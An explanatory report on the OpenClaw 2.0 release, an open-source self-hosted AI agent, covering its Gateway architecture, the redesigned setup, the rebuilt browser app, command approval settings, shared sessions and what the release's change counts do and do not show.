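# OpenClaw 2.0: the new setup, the rebuilt browser app and the feature readiness ratings

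## What is OpenClaw, and how did a setup project become version 2.0?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through a browser or messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers, an agent is software that uses a language model and tools to carry out tasks such as reading mail, running commands or sending messages. The programmer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw in Austria in November 2025 as a weekend project, and a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after it. On 30 August 2026 the project released version 2.0, numbered 2026.8.1, with a simpler setup and a rebuilt browser app. About a month earlier, it had announced a public scorecard rating how ready each feature is for production use. The release and the ratings both relate to Steinberger's stated aim of making agents usable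 by people with no technical training.

### How the parts fit together

OpenClaw's central component is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously in the background. It holds the conversations, credentials and access to tools, and everything else connects to it. OpenClaw is self-hosted, meaning the Gateway runs on a machine the user controls, such as a laptop or server, instead of on a vendor's service.

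Users mostly reach the Gateway through a messaging service such as Telegram or Slack, called a channel, or through the browser app. The Gateway serves the browser app, which the documentation calls the Control UI. A command line and apps for Mac, iPhone and Android connect to the same process. This design predates 2.0. A May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* already describes one Gateway per machine, with the browser, the command line and the apps as its clients.

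The language model comes from a provider, either a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic or a program that runs a model locally. Self-hosting therefore covers the Gateway but not necessarily the model. If the provider is a company, the text the model processes still leaves the user's machine.

In an example from the 2.0 release post, your brother asks over iMessage which iPad you bought for your father. Instead of searching your mail for the receipt, you tell the agent to find the answer and send it to him. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* explains the technical steps between a request like this and the reply.

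If the instruction comes in by Telegram, the Gateway receives it and finds the session it belongs to. A session is one continuing conversation or task, with its history and context. By default, direct messages share a main session, while each group chat has its own. OpenClaw handles one run at a time within a session, so that two messages in quick succession cannot rewrite the same history at once. It then assembles the model's input from a base prompt, the earlier conversation, any relevant instructions and a list of the tools the model may use for that run. The Gateway applies the user's restrictions before this step, so tools the user has ruled out never appear on the list.

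The model can return text or a request to use a tool, with the details filled in (search the mailbox for an iPad receipt, say). OpenClaw checks that the request has the right form, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which may then request another tool, in this case one that sends a message to the brother. This repeats until the model makes no more requests. OpenClaw then sends the reply back to Telegram and saves the exchange in the session. By default, a single attempt by a model can take up to 48 hours.

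A tool is a single action that the model can request. OpenClaw's *Overview* of its capabilities distinguishes tools from skills and plugins, which are easily confused with them. A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task, and it gives the agent no new abilities. For example, an agent that can already read mail and send messages might have a skill describing how to pick out letters from a school. A plugin is an installable package of code that adds abilities, such as a new channel, provider or tool.

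OpenClaw's tools act on the user's real files and accounts. Sandboxing, which runs the agent's code in an isolated environment to limit what it can touch, is off by default, according to OpenClaw's page on its architecture (OpenClaw, 2026).

### From a WhatsApp relay to a foundation

OpenClaw started as a much smaller project, a command-line relay for WhatsApp called Warelay. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced its names through the history of its README, the file that introduces a software project to visitors. The title was Warelay on 24 November 2025 and Clawdis, a gateway for AI agents, on 3 December. By 19 December the README described the project as a "Personal AI Assistant", and it kept that description through three more names: Clawdbot on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January.

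The name Moltbot lasted three days. According to the project's lore page, Anthropic had asked for a change from Clawdbot on trademark grounds. Steinberger's assistant at the time was called Clawd and ran on Anthropic's model Claude. Parts of that page date the community's choice of the name OpenClaw to 27 January, so the page is not fully reliable on this history, and Willison's dated record is the better guide.

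In February Steinberger took a job at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger made the same promise when he announced the move, and said his next mission was to build "an agent that even my mum can use".

The foundation followed in July, with the software company Red Hat as a founding member. It is a 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity. In its announcement, OpenClaw named four major donors but not the amounts they gave: Offline Holdings, Lobster Computer Company, the University of Michigan (the largest donor) and OpenAI. It also named ten full-time staff, the project's first, with six in engineering and four in operations. AI Engineer's directory of organisations in the field lists Dave Morin as the foundation's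 chair.

OpenClaw is legally separate from OpenAI, and its MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code. If users disliked where OpenAI or the foundation took the project, they could continue with their own copy. But according to the same announcement, Steinberger will keep making the decisions, "especially the technical ones", while he leads a team inside OpenAI that works on shared product improvements. OpenAI also helps pay for the project's use of AI models. The documentation's statement that "no lab owns it" is true, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's commitment when judging how much influence the company has.

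### The accidental release

Hannes Rudolph, who runs the project's community work, explained how the version came about in "OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally", published on the day of the release. The team had set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app. Installation would start from what was already available on a newcomer's computer, such as a ChatGPT subscription or a local model, and much of the configuration would move to after the first conversation.

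OpenClaw said in that post that doing both jobs properly meant carrying the cleanup through the rest of the product, and the release also changed messaging, memory, skills, automations, plugins and security. The setup puts off most of its questions, so they have to appear elsewhere later, and a browser app that shows ongoing work depends on how the Gateway stores that work.

Rudolph's second explanation was that the team was growing and the volume of work had outgrown both the underlying code and the process for shipping it, so the team reworked the two together. The foundation had announced its first paid staff in July, which fits this account. Team members were also using their agents to build the release and wanted to hand tasks to one another, but OpenClaw had no way to bring in a colleague without losing what the agent already knew. This led the team to add shared sessions, which several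 people can join.

The word "accidentally" should perhaps not be taken too literally, because the setup work was deliberate and staged. The release includes updates to a written plan, with at least seven phases, for redesigning onboarding, the guided steps between installation and a first working conversation. But nobody seems to have planned how much else would come with the setup work.

All this stopped releases for nearly seven weeks before 2.0. Until then, the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, or one every 2.2 days. Counting back from 2.0 puts the start of the pause in mid-July and the start of the 230 days in the last week of November 2025, so the 106 releases appear to be everything the project had shipped since its first days.

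The project had also had trouble at its old pace. In the spring, Steinberger wrote a post called "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week" about releases 2026.4.24 and 2026.4.29. Rudolph said the team waited so long for 2.0 to avoid giving people an update that broke what they already had, and to make sure it worked for newcomers too. That is a sensible reason to wait, but it doesn't show whether the team succeeded.

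### What the numbers count

According to Rudolph's post, the release had 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project, and more than 16,000 pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a maintainer (someone with authority over the code) can merge into the product. The release accounted for about half of all the pull requests OpenClaw had ever merged. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) and a TechSpot report give the same totals, but both were very likely repeating the project's count, so they add little evidence that it is accurate.

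If half of the changes came in this release, the other half, also around 16,000, came in the 230 days before it, or about 70 a day. If all the work for 2.0 had been done during the pause, the rate would have been over 330 a day. The true rate was somewhat lower, because some of the changes were probably under way before July, but the work clearly sped up. Later releases returned to a more ordinary size. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* lists 1,186 pull requests from 281 contributors, and OpenClaw counted 784 from 134 for another release.

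The release notes allow a closer look at what the total contains. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* puts the full record at 17,675 pull requests and commits (a commit is a single recorded change, which a maintainer can also make directly, without a pull request). Of these, 6,364, or 36%, mainly concern the people who build OpenClaw. They break down as follows:

| Changes mainly for maintainers | Number |
|---|---|
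| Improvements or features | 27 |
| Fixes | 251 |
| Documentation | 70 |
| Internal maintenance | 6,016 |
| Total | 6,364 |

That still leaves 11,311 changes in the parts that users see. The maintainers' share supports Rudolph's account that the release process was being rebuilt, because many of the items deal with automated tests and the tools for publishing releases.

But a count of changes gives every change the same weight. One item crops the white space from a banner image. Five pull requests went into a single documentation page: one to add it, one for the diagrams, one for an introduction, one to restructure that introduction and one for a bridging paragraph. Three entries with nearly the same title keep a performance check advisory for test versions. Another withdraws some changes to Slack approvals. One restores the browser app's sidebar "after accidental truncation"; a change that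 breaks something and the change that repairs it both add to the total.

The number of pull requests is also a poor guide to how much human attention each one had. OpenClaw welcomes changes written with the help of AI, which Steinberger calls "prompt requests", and a documentation change in this release removed the rule that contributors must disclose such help. When an agent can draft a change in minutes, the main limit is the time people have for review, which the totals do not measure. The 569 newcomers are good evidence that outsiders can get work into the project, but people new to a codebase know less about what their changes might break.

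Some of the least visible changes may have improved quality the most. Several fix the tests themselves. One makes the system report failed test suites accurately, and another stops a check from passing when the published description of the Gateway's protocol no longer matches the code. These fixes make later test results more reliable, but they also mean that some earlier passes were less reliable than they seemed.

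Judging whether 2.0 is good would require figures such as how often a fresh installation fails, how many upgrades break a working setup, or how much of each feature the tests cover. The scorecard includes a measure of test coverage. The size of the release shows only how much there was to get right. Because some 11,000 changes reached users at once after months of small updates, a fault would be harder than usual to trace to its cause.

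## What happens when someone installs OpenClaw 2.0?

To install OpenClaw, a user puts the program on a computer, connects a language model, starts the Gateway and opens a first conversation. The earlier setup also took newcomers through networking, messaging channels and skills before the agent had answered anything. Version 2.0 gets the model working first and leaves most of the rest for later.

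### Getting the program onto the computer

On Mac or Linux, the user pastes one line into a terminal, which downloads an installation script from the project's website and runs it. Windows users do the same in PowerShell, a command line that comes with Windows. According to OpenClaw's *Installer internals*, the script installs Node.js, which runs OpenClaw's code, if the computer lacks it. It then installs OpenClaw and can start onboarding. Another script for Mac and Linux keeps everything in a folder in the user's home directory, so it needs no administrator rights.

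Supplying Node.js saves people from tracking which versions OpenClaw accepts. Version 22.22.3 was recent enough around the time of 2.0, according to OpenClaw's README, but the current guide, *Getting started*, requires at least 24.16 or 26.1.

Mac users can avoid the terminal by downloading an app. If they open it from the Downloads folder, it can offer to move itself to Applications, where updates and launching at login work properly. For Windows, the guide recommends the Windows Hub app as the easiest route. OpenClaw can also run in WSL, a Linux environment inside Windows. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends WSL for skills that need Linux but notes that native Windows is often simpler. Version 2026.8.2 added a Linux desktop companion for x86-64 machines (most PCs).

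The user first sees a security notice. In NVIDIA's walkthrough, the user reads and accepts a disclaimer, then picks "Quick start" and then "One agent". In the current Quick start, the notice is one line pointing to the security guide.

### Finding a model and testing it

Onboarding then searches the computer for a way to access a model. It looks for sign-ins from Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic. It also looks for API keys, which are passwords that providers issue for programs to use, and for models in Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that run models locally. If it finds nothing that works, the user chooses a provider and signs in or pastes a key.

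The search can find a sign-in that a coding tool has saved on the machine. OpenClaw's release post described this as starting from existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, which could give the wrong impression. Someone who pays for ChatGPT but only uses it in a browser probably has no such sign-in and will have to log in during setup. The fastest route therefore favours people who already use a coding agent, most of whom are programmers.

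Setup is slightly longer for Google users because version 2.0 no longer accepts credentials from Google's Gemini command-line tool. They now sign in through a method that Google supports.

Next, OpenClaw sends a real request to the chosen model and saves the model and credentials only if the model answers. A failed attempt does not change any earlier working setup. The old wizard only warned the user if it did not recognise the model or found no credentials, so an expired key could presumably pass setup and fail at the first message.

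The test is an improvement, but it shows only that the connection works at that moment. It can't show whether a subscription's usage allowance will last the day, and for hosted models, an answer to a short request is little evidence of how well the model uses tools.

Some models also need a plugin to run. Since 2026.8.2, setup has shown where the plugin comes from and what it can do before activating the model. If the user declines, the attempt ends, and OpenClaw does not quietly switch to another connection. This is good practice, though a newcomer may not know enough to decide.

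### From the Gateway to the first conversation

Once the model has answered, setup prepares the workspace, a folder that holds the agent's instructions and identity files. It also gets the Gateway running. The user can name the agent. If the chosen settings would open the Gateway to the network without authentication, the installation stops before it changes anything.

On a computer with a desktop, the browser app opens and the user can type a first message. A server reached over SSH (a remote command line) has no browser to open, so setup prints a sign-in link and instructions for using it from another machine. In Quick Start, introduced in 2026.9.1, the link works only once and contains no reusable credentials. Users can also chat in the terminal.

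The desktop apps follow the same order with some differences. The Mac app waits for the user to answer the system's request for local network access, and it opens the browser app only when the connection is ready. The Linux app can resume an interrupted model activation. On any of the three systems, if the Gateway is on a different machine, the app connects to it and does not need a second Gateway.

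A built-in configuration and repair assistant called Ask OpenClaw can handle much of the remaining setup. Users can chat with it to set up web search and supported skills or change settings on a local Gateway. Onboarding also scans the computer's installed apps and recommends matching plugins and skills. It ends with an optional step to connect a channel such as Telegram.

The model test comes so early because users finish setup by talking to the agent, which needs a working model. Relying on a conversation also makes setup harder for people with a small local model, which may not be good enough to guide them through it. According to OpenClaw's installation notes for 2.0, the team had to make changes to keep the setup conversation practical on local models.

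New users can import their settings from Claude, Codex or another agent called Hermes. OpenClaw prepares the import in a temporary area and checks the model connection there before activating the new setup. If the source files change in the meantime, it stops the import.

### What the earlier wizard asked first

The earlier wizard ran in the terminal and covered everything in one sitting. OpenClaw's reference page for it lists the stages, which compare with the current Quick start as follows:

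| Earlier wizard | Quick start now |
|---|---|
| Choose a provider and model, then sign in or enter a key | Finds and tests existing access; asks only if none works |
| Choose a workspace folder | Uses a default |
| Choose the Gateway's port, network address, login method and remote access | Uses defaults; the user can change them later |
| Connect channels such as WhatsApp or Telegram | Optional, after the first conversation |
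| Install the background service | One yes-or-no question |
| Check that the Gateway is healthy | Automatic |
| Choose a package manager and install skills | Later, partly through Ask OpenClaw |

Some of the old questions were hard to understand without technical knowledge. In the Gateway stage, users chose whether to store the Gateway's access token as plain text or as a reference to a secret kept elsewhere. In the skills stage, they chose between npm, pnpm and bun, three tools for installing JavaScript packages.

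OpenClaw said it "cut or simplified a lot of configuration" but did not list the changes. Comparing the two versions suggests that it postponed far more than it removed. The clearest removals are small: a duplicate Codex entry in the list of providers, and instructions for people who had used the installer to go through onboarding again. The old questions remain in Custom setup or the settings, and `openclaw onboard --classic` brings back the step-by-step wizard. The classic wizard can also continue without a working model, which is useful for preparing a server first.

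Some of the improvement came before 2.0. OpenClaw (2026) announced a major onboarding overhaul in version 2026.7.1, on 13 July. The name "QuickStart" is also older than 2.0. Codecademy's *Open Claw Tutorial* follows the old wizard, where the QuickStart mode fills in safe defaults and then asks the user to choose a model.

### Quick Start and an agent that has to stay on

The current Quick Start begins with the command `npx openclaw@latest`, which runs OpenClaw without a separate installation step. If the computer has usable model access, the user makes one choice and the browser app opens.

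When this path was first released in 2026.9.1, the Gateway ran inside the terminal window that had started it and stopped when the user pressed Ctrl+C. The settings survived, but the agent did not keep running unless the user separately installed the background service.

A stopped Gateway is harmless for someone trying out a chat in the browser. But OpenClaw's own example of a simple, useful job is an agent that watches an inbox for emails from a child's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. While the Gateway is stopped, the agent doesn't check the inbox or send messages. The user gets no warning, because the Gateway would have to send it. A parent could easily assume that the school had not written.

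The current guide deals with most of this by adding the question "Keep OpenClaw running in the background?" If the user agrees, OpenClaw installs a permanent copy of itself and runs the Gateway from that copy. Without the permanent copy, clearing the temporary cache where `npx` keeps programs would remove the files the service needs. If the user declines, the Gateway stays in the terminal as before.

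To run in the background, the service uses a LaunchAgent on a Mac, a systemd user unit on Linux and a Scheduled Task on Windows. According to the reference page for the earlier wizard, the Mac service needs a logged-in user. On Linux, that wizard tried to change a setting so the Gateway would keep running after the user logged out, which could require an administrator's password. If Windows blocks creation of the task, OpenClaw instead uses an item that starts when the user logs in.

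None of these services can keep a sleeping laptop working, so an agent that has to act overnight needs a computer that stays awake and online, which is a larger commitment than the yes-or-no question suggests. OpenClaw can install updates unattended only when one of these services is managing the Gateway.

### Running the model on the same computer

Version 2.0 could already find local models, and in the browser app and on the Mac it could also download and set one up. Its release notes list several corrections to how setup chose between models. One made setup prefer stronger local models, another made the command-line setup choose the smallest capable model in Ollama, and a third fixed a case where setup picked a huge one. A stronger model is more likely to handle tools well but may be too slow to use.

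The guided setup in OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* makes more of this decision for the user. It uses llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, and recommends a model based on the available memory, graphics hardware and disk space. Before downloading anything, it shows the model, the download size and the name of the computer that will run the model. The name is useful because the browser may be open on a different machine from the Gateway.

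OpenClaw then checks that the model can answer a request and use a tool to read a real file. The model becomes the default only if it passes both checks. The second check goes beyond the test for hosted models and is worth having, because a model that cannot use tools is of little use as an agent.

The smallest option needs at least 8 GiB of memory, and larger models need more and sometimes a graphics processor. A reply can take several minutes if the model runs only on the computer's main processor. The recommended models handle only text. To help them work, setup gives them a shorter list of tools, but on a Gateway with several agents this can also change the tools available to the other agents. The check also intermittently rejects a model, which OpenClaw listed as a separate problem that this release had not resolved.

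Someone who uses a local model doesn't need an account with a provider, but the model is a large download and the agent may be very slow. By 10 November 2026 the project had reached version 2026.11.3, and Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) lists no new features or options for that version.

### Pairing a phone

The iPhone, iPad and Android apps connect to a Gateway on another machine, so setting up the app means pairing it with a Gateway that is already running. Version 2.0 puts pairing first. The user scans a QR code or types a setup code, and can still enter the Gateway's address and credentials by hand.

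On an iPhone or iPad, one scan can pair the device and open the app if the connection is trusted or matches the code. Otherwise, the app stops and prompts for approval. The app explains pairing before requesting access to the local network, and the user can decide on each optional permission separately. On Android, pairing again keeps the user's earlier location and notification choices.

The official apps show whether the phone has Full or Limited access to the Gateway. If the connection to another machine is unencrypted, OpenClaw keeps the phone on Limited access. This is a sensible default because someone on the same network might be able to read unencrypted traffic, and the limit applies even if the user doesn't understand the risk.

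### Does it take five minutes?

According to OpenClaw's current guide, a newcomer can install the program, complete onboarding and start chatting in about five minutes, though signing in to a provider and optional setup can take longer. The user first needs a suitable version of Node.js and either an existing sign-in or an API key. By the end, the user should have a running Gateway, a connected model and a working conversation in the browser.

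Five minutes seems plausible for a programmer who already uses Codex or Claude Code, since there is little to do except wait for the download. The estimate is much less useful for anyone else because it leaves out opening an account with a provider, getting a key and downloading a local model.

It also leaves out channels, through which many people would want to use the agent. According to the guide, Telegram is the quickest to connect and needs only a bot token, but a newcomer has to find out what that is and create one. Under the default described for the earlier wizard, the first direct message to the agent then produces a pairing code, which the owner has to approve with a typed command. Some channels also need a plugin. The school-email example would also need access to the inbox, so a first useful job would take quite a bit longer to reach than a first conversation.

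Another reason to doubt that the figure measures the new setup is that an older copy of OpenClaw's *Getting started* has the same sentence, with the same "about 5 minutes", for a version that expected every user to bring an API key. If both estimates are right, the redesign saved no time on this measure, but it is more likely that nobody timed either version carefully.

Outside reports don't establish how long setup takes. ClawBeat's *Set up OpenClaw 2.0 with Gemini in 60 Seconds* (2026) gives a time of under a minute with five commands, but it is an AI-generated summary of someone else's tutorial and doesn't report who was timed or what was already on the computer. *OpenClaw 2.0 Makes Installation Easy* praises the simpler setup but doesn't time it. A useful trial would give people with no programming experience a computer without Node.js or a coding agent, and record how many reached a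 working conversation and how long they took.

### When setup fails

Connecting the model appears to be the most fragile part of installation. The installation notes for 2.0 list about 130 fixes for finding, signing in to or testing a model, compared with 25 for the basic installation. The number of fixes is an imperfect guide to how often users run into trouble, because this code was new and has to work with many providers. But the faults varied widely. Sign-ins hung, setup warned about missing credentials just after the user had entered a key, and one screen got stuck on "Checking this Gateway".

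In 2.0, the team fixed three problems with the basic installation. The Windows installer rejected versions of Node.js that it should have accepted, and it could not continue in the same session after Windows had installed Node.js for it. The installation could also run out of memory on low-memory computers. In 2026.9.1, the team fixed another Windows fault that made the installer treat harmless warnings as failures.

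Since then, the main failures should appear like this:

| Problem | What the user sees | What OpenClaw does |
|---|---|---|
| No model access works | An error or a list of providers | Lets the user retry or connect one by hand |
| The model fails its test | A failed check | Keeps the previous model and settings |
| The Gateway does not start | The original error, with recovery hints | Keeps the user inside setup |
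| The browser does not open | A report of the failed launch | Offers a way to open the app by hand |
| Setup and the Gateway use different folders | A mismatch warning | Stops before writing to the wrong place |
| The disk fills up while setup writes workspace files | A failed setup | Leaves no new half-written file, so the user can free space and retry |

If an install script is set to skip starting the service, OpenClaw's setup can return a success code even though nobody can reach the Gateway. The script therefore has to read the health report as well.

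For problems that persist, OpenClaw has a repair command, `openclaw doctor`. It reports the problems it finds, and with `--fix` it also repairs the configurations it supports. When a repair affects the Gateway's stored data, Doctor coordinates with the background service, keeps its settings and checks that the service works after any restart. If the shell completion files are ready but Doctor cannot edit the user's terminal profile, it gives the user a command that works in the current window. The user still has to fix the file permissions to make the change permanent.

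Version 2.0 corrected several false alarms in Doctor, including reports of provider failures that had not happened. Until 2026.8.2, Doctor could keep the database open after finishing a repair, which blocked the Gateway from restarting.

A newer command, `openclaw triage`, is better suited to people who cannot interpret such a report. It runs read-only checks, writes a description of the problem that leaves out passwords, raw messages and raw logs, and offers to pass it to Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw's own agent on the computer. Nothing leaves the machine until the user chooses one. All three need a working model, so a newcomer who has neither Claude Code nor Codex and whose model sign-in failed has only Doctor's findings and the troubleshooting pages.

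## How does the rebuilt browser app work, alone and with other people?

Setup ends in the browser app, the Control UI. The agent works inside the Gateway, and the page only displays that work and sends the agent instructions. Closing the tab therefore doesn't stop a task, and the same task can be open in several browsers, for one person or several.

### How the page connects to the Gateway

By default, the Gateway serves the page on port 18789, a numbered entry point on the computer. Once the page loads, it connects back to the same port over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can send data at any time. When the user sends a message, the Gateway confirms receipt immediately, then passes on the reply and the agent's tool activity as they arrive. The earlier app already worked this way, according to OpenClaw's *Control UI*, which dates from before 2.0, so the rebuild seems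 to have changed what people see much more than how the page connects.

A new browser has to pass two checks, authentication and pairing. It authenticates with a token, a password, or an identity supplied by the private-network service Tailscale or by a sign-in proxy. For pairing, each browser profile creates its own device identity, which someone in charge of the Gateway has to approve once.

A browser on the Gateway's own computer gets this approval automatically, so people who install OpenClaw on a laptop and use it there may never notice the second check. The first attempt from anywhere else usually fails with the message "pairing required". The owner then runs one command to list the waiting requests and another to approve the right one. The approval lasts until someone revokes it, but a user who switches browsers or clears the browser's data has to pair again.

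A paired browser can have permission to read, to write or to administer the Gateway. If it requests more access, its existing approval keeps working while the new request is pending. In 2.0, a user with limited access can request administrator access from the app, and an existing administrator has to approve that device. If no administrator can get in, the person who controls the Gateway's machine can restore access with a link created on that machine.

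### Opening the app from another device

To use the app from a second computer, a user can create an SSH tunnel, which makes the remote Gateway available at a local address. Tailscale Serve is often more convenient because it provides an encrypted address and can confirm the user's identity. If the owner has allowed this, a browser with a device identity can skip manual approval. The Gateway can also listen on the local network, where each new browser needs approval.

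People are most likely to run into trouble when they open the app over a local network. Browsers withhold some cryptographic functions from pages that arrive unencrypted from another machine, and OpenClaw needs those functions to create a device identity, so the page may load but fail to connect. openskynet's *Control UI*, a fork's older copy of the documentation, recommends using an encrypted address or opening the app on the Gateway's own computer. On Windows, a firewall can also block the network address even though the page works on that computer. The command `openclaw gateway status --deep` reports likely blocks.

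Mistakes that let too many people in are worse. OpenClaw once had a setting that relaxed the identity check for unencrypted connections. According to GitLab's advisory database, if an operator turned it on and exposed the Gateway over plain HTTP, someone with a leaked or intercepted token could get privileged access without a paired device. The project fixed the flaw, and version 2.0 replaced the old guidance on insecure sign-in.

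Another flaw affected Gateways behind a proxy that signs people in. In affected versions, a page from an untrusted website could connect through the proxy, inherit the visitor's identity and open an administrator session, according to OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286*, which rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10. Each flaw required a particular kind of deployment, and neither would have affected someone who only opened the browser app on the Gateway's own computer.

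### From control panel to conversation

The earlier app had a chat with live tool output, but much of the app was a control panel for whoever ran the Gateway. By default, its sidebar pinned only the Overview page, above the recent sessions. Other pages, such as channels, scheduled jobs, devices, configuration and logs, were under "More". A debugging page let the user send raw calls to the Gateway.

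Version 2.0 opens directly into a conversation. To start another, the user goes to a New session screen and chooses the agent, the model, how much it should reason, the folder, and the computer that will run the work. Before, a new chat was blank and used whatever defaults were active.

The sidebar shows which sessions are running or need attention. Users can group sessions by project or person, search old transcripts and archive several sessions at once. They can also find work started in other coding agents, such as Codex and Claude Code, though how much of it they can continue from OpenClaw depends on the agent.

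The user can keep typing while the agent is busy. By default, a new message steers the task in progress, so an instruction such as "use the other folder" takes effect without a restart. The user can also queue messages for later, then edit or reorder them. Typing `/btw` opens a side conversation for a question unrelated to the task.

Users can now do many jobs beside the chat that used to need another program. According to OpenClaw, an administrator can open and edit existing text files there, and if the agent changes the same file in the meantime, the editor reports a conflict instead of overwriting the newer version. A Changes panel shows what the agent has altered. A browser panel shows the browser that the agent controls, and the user can click and type in it or mark up a screenshot for the agent.

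At launch, the editor could not create or delete files, the Changes panel was read-only, and the button for proposing a code change led to GitHub.

Settings moved to a full page with a search box, where plugins, channels, devices and pairing each have their own place. If the user enters an invalid value, the draft stays on screen so they can correct it. In 2.0, the model providers page showed quotas, balances and spending but was read-only. In the current version, described in OpenClaw's *Settings*, users can add and remove provider accounts on that page.

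The app now keeps a limited, unencrypted copy of recent transcripts in the browser profile so that it can show old conversations quickly. That is a reason not to open it on a borrowed computer. The app also has a built-in terminal, which is a command line on the Gateway's machine. Before 2.0, the terminal was off by default, and the documentation warned that nothing confined it. It is now on by default for administrators, according to OpenClaw's *Panels and docks*.

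Incognito sessions don't store a transcript. OpenClaw keeps the conversation only in memory, so it disappears when the Gateway restarts. The model provider still receives the messages, and any files the agent writes remain.

### One task, from request to result

Suppose a user keeps a club's website in a folder on the Gateway's computer and wants the agent to correct a meeting date and publish the page. On the New session screen, the user picks the folder, types the request and sends it. As of 2026.9.1, the message appears on screen immediately, and if OpenClaw fails to create the session, the user gets the draft back.

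The agent looks for the date and edits the file. Each tool call appears as a row in the conversation with its result, and the edit appears as a comparison of the old and new lines. If something looks wrong, the user can stop the work there.

Publishing runs a command that affects something outside the folder. If the session's settings require approval for that command, the run waits and a card appears in the conversation. Anyone looking at another part of the app sees an unobtrusive indicator that something needs attention. Version 2026.9.1 added the name of the requesting session to these cards, which helps when several agents are waiting. A request stays open until someone decides on it, even if they close the list of requests. People with review-only access can read the request but can't approve it.

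When the user approves the command, the Gateway runs it and the result appears below. The agent then gives its final reply, and the intermediate steps collapse into a line headed "Worked for", which the user can reopen. Unresolved errors and pending approvals stay visible.

Whether the card appears at all depends on the permissions the user has chosen. The documentation is most specific about an agent typing into a terminal that the user has opened in the same session:

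| Session permission | When the agent wants to type into the terminal |
|---|---|
| Full access | OpenClaw sends the input immediately |
| Ask me | The user must approve that exact input, once |
| Auto-review | The user must approve that exact input, once |
| Read only | OpenClaw blocks the input |

Someone who chooses Full access to avoid interruptions therefore gives up this check. In 2.0, permission changes took effect only on the next run. Since 2026.8.2, they also apply to active runs, so a user who sees an agent going wrong can restrict it during that run.

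Users still need to understand a command to make a sensible decision about it. Since 2026.9.2, a tool call can include a short description of its purpose, with the full command and result underneath. This makes a long task much easier to follow, but the agent writes the description, so it covers only what the agent meant to do. Users need to check the result to see whether it worked.

### What the later versions added

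With version 2026.8.2, users no longer have to leave a page to ask the agent about it. A keyboard shortcut opens Home, the agent's main conversation, in a panel beside the current page. OpenClaw can attach a reference to that page, including the session, the visible file and any text the user adds, so the agent can tell what "this" means in a question like "what does this mean?" The user can remove the reference before sending the message. In the current version, the panel doesn't show the reference after the message is sent, so the user has to open Home as a full page to inspect it.

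The same version added background sessions. The user writes a request on the New session screen, starts it with Ctrl+Enter or Cmd+Enter, and stays on the current page. A notice appears when the work finishes.

In version 2026.9.1, the app began drawing diagrams inside the conversation. Models often describe flowcharts in Mermaid, a text notation that readers previously had to paste into another tool to see as a diagram. OpenClaw now draws the diagram once the text is complete and keeps the source available. It first converts the drawing to a passive image so that text written by a model cannot run code in the page.

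The layout changed most in version 2026.9.2. Until then, the tools sat around the conversation. According to OpenClaw, the user can now put a dashboard, browser, terminal or file in the main area and move the conversation to the side. One control swaps the two, another expands the main view to fill the space, and a third restores the earlier arrangement. The current version saves the side panel's layout separately for each session. On a phone, the selected tool fills the screen.

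A dashboard is a board of small displays, or widgets, that belongs to a session. The agent can build one on request. If the right skill is available, the user types `/dashboard` and describes what the board should show. A parent might ask for the week's homework deadlines. Closing the view leaves the saved board intact, but reloading the page restarts the widgets, so anything the user has typed into them may be lost.

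### Did the app get faster?

The rebuilt browser app probably loads faster, though the figures come from tests and not from ordinary use. gmagazine's *OpenClaw Releases OpenClaw 2.0*, republished from another outlet, reports that start-up time in a test harness fell from about 1.6 seconds to 575 milliseconds, and that the number of JavaScript files the browser requested fell from 140 to 45. Fewer requests should help most on a slow connection to a distant Gateway.

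The OpenClaw project measured faster switching between sessions in 2026.9.1, but said that the results came from controlled local tests and artificially long session lists, and that not all users should expect the same gain. In one of the measured cases, the message box became ready slightly later than before. The changes don't affect how long the model takes to answer, which for many tasks will be the longer wait.

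### Bringing in another person

Sharing a session and running it in the cloud are separate features, though the project presented them as one, "shared cloud sessions". Two people can share a session that runs on a laptop, and one person can use a cloud machine alone.

Sharing works best when the Gateway can identify each person. If everyone uses the same token or password, they all appear as one owner, with the same name and preferences. Pairing each person's browser doesn't solve this, because pairing identifies the device rather than the person. A team needs personal sign-in, for example through Tailscale, so that each person has their own profile.

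According to OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*, a session can be Shared, Read-only, Suggest or Draft. A colleague can open a Shared session in the browser, see its history and write to the agent directly. In a Suggest session, the colleague proposes a message and someone with more access decides whether to send it. An accepted suggestion runs with the permissions of the person who accepted it, and a label credits its author. A Draft stays out of other people's sidebars until its creator publishes it, though administrators can still see it.

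Each session keeps the same creator, but its owner can change. To hand over a session, someone opens its menu and chooses a colleague under "Assign to…", or the colleague chooses "Assign to me". The colleague then continues the same conversation rather than a copy.

That makes it fairly clear what passes on:

- The new owner gets the conversation, its files and the agent's work so far.
- The session keeps the model account selected for it, so a colleague's messages may use up the creator's allowance.
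- The new owner's personal instructions to the agent replace the previous owner's, even when someone else is writing.
- The new owner does not gain the creator's permissions. Only the creator or an administrator can archive the session or make it public.

A handover keeps the saved conversation, including older messages, for the new owner to read. OpenClaw describes this as keeping "the context intact", but the model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw condenses long histories into summaries. A colleague who takes over a long task may therefore be using an agent that works partly from a summary, just as the previous owner was.

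Several people can also work in a session at the same time. They can see who else is present and watch each other's messages being typed. These previews are never saved in the conversation or sent to the model. If two people steer the same task at once, OpenClaw may merge their messages into one turn, and the transcript can't always show who contributed what.

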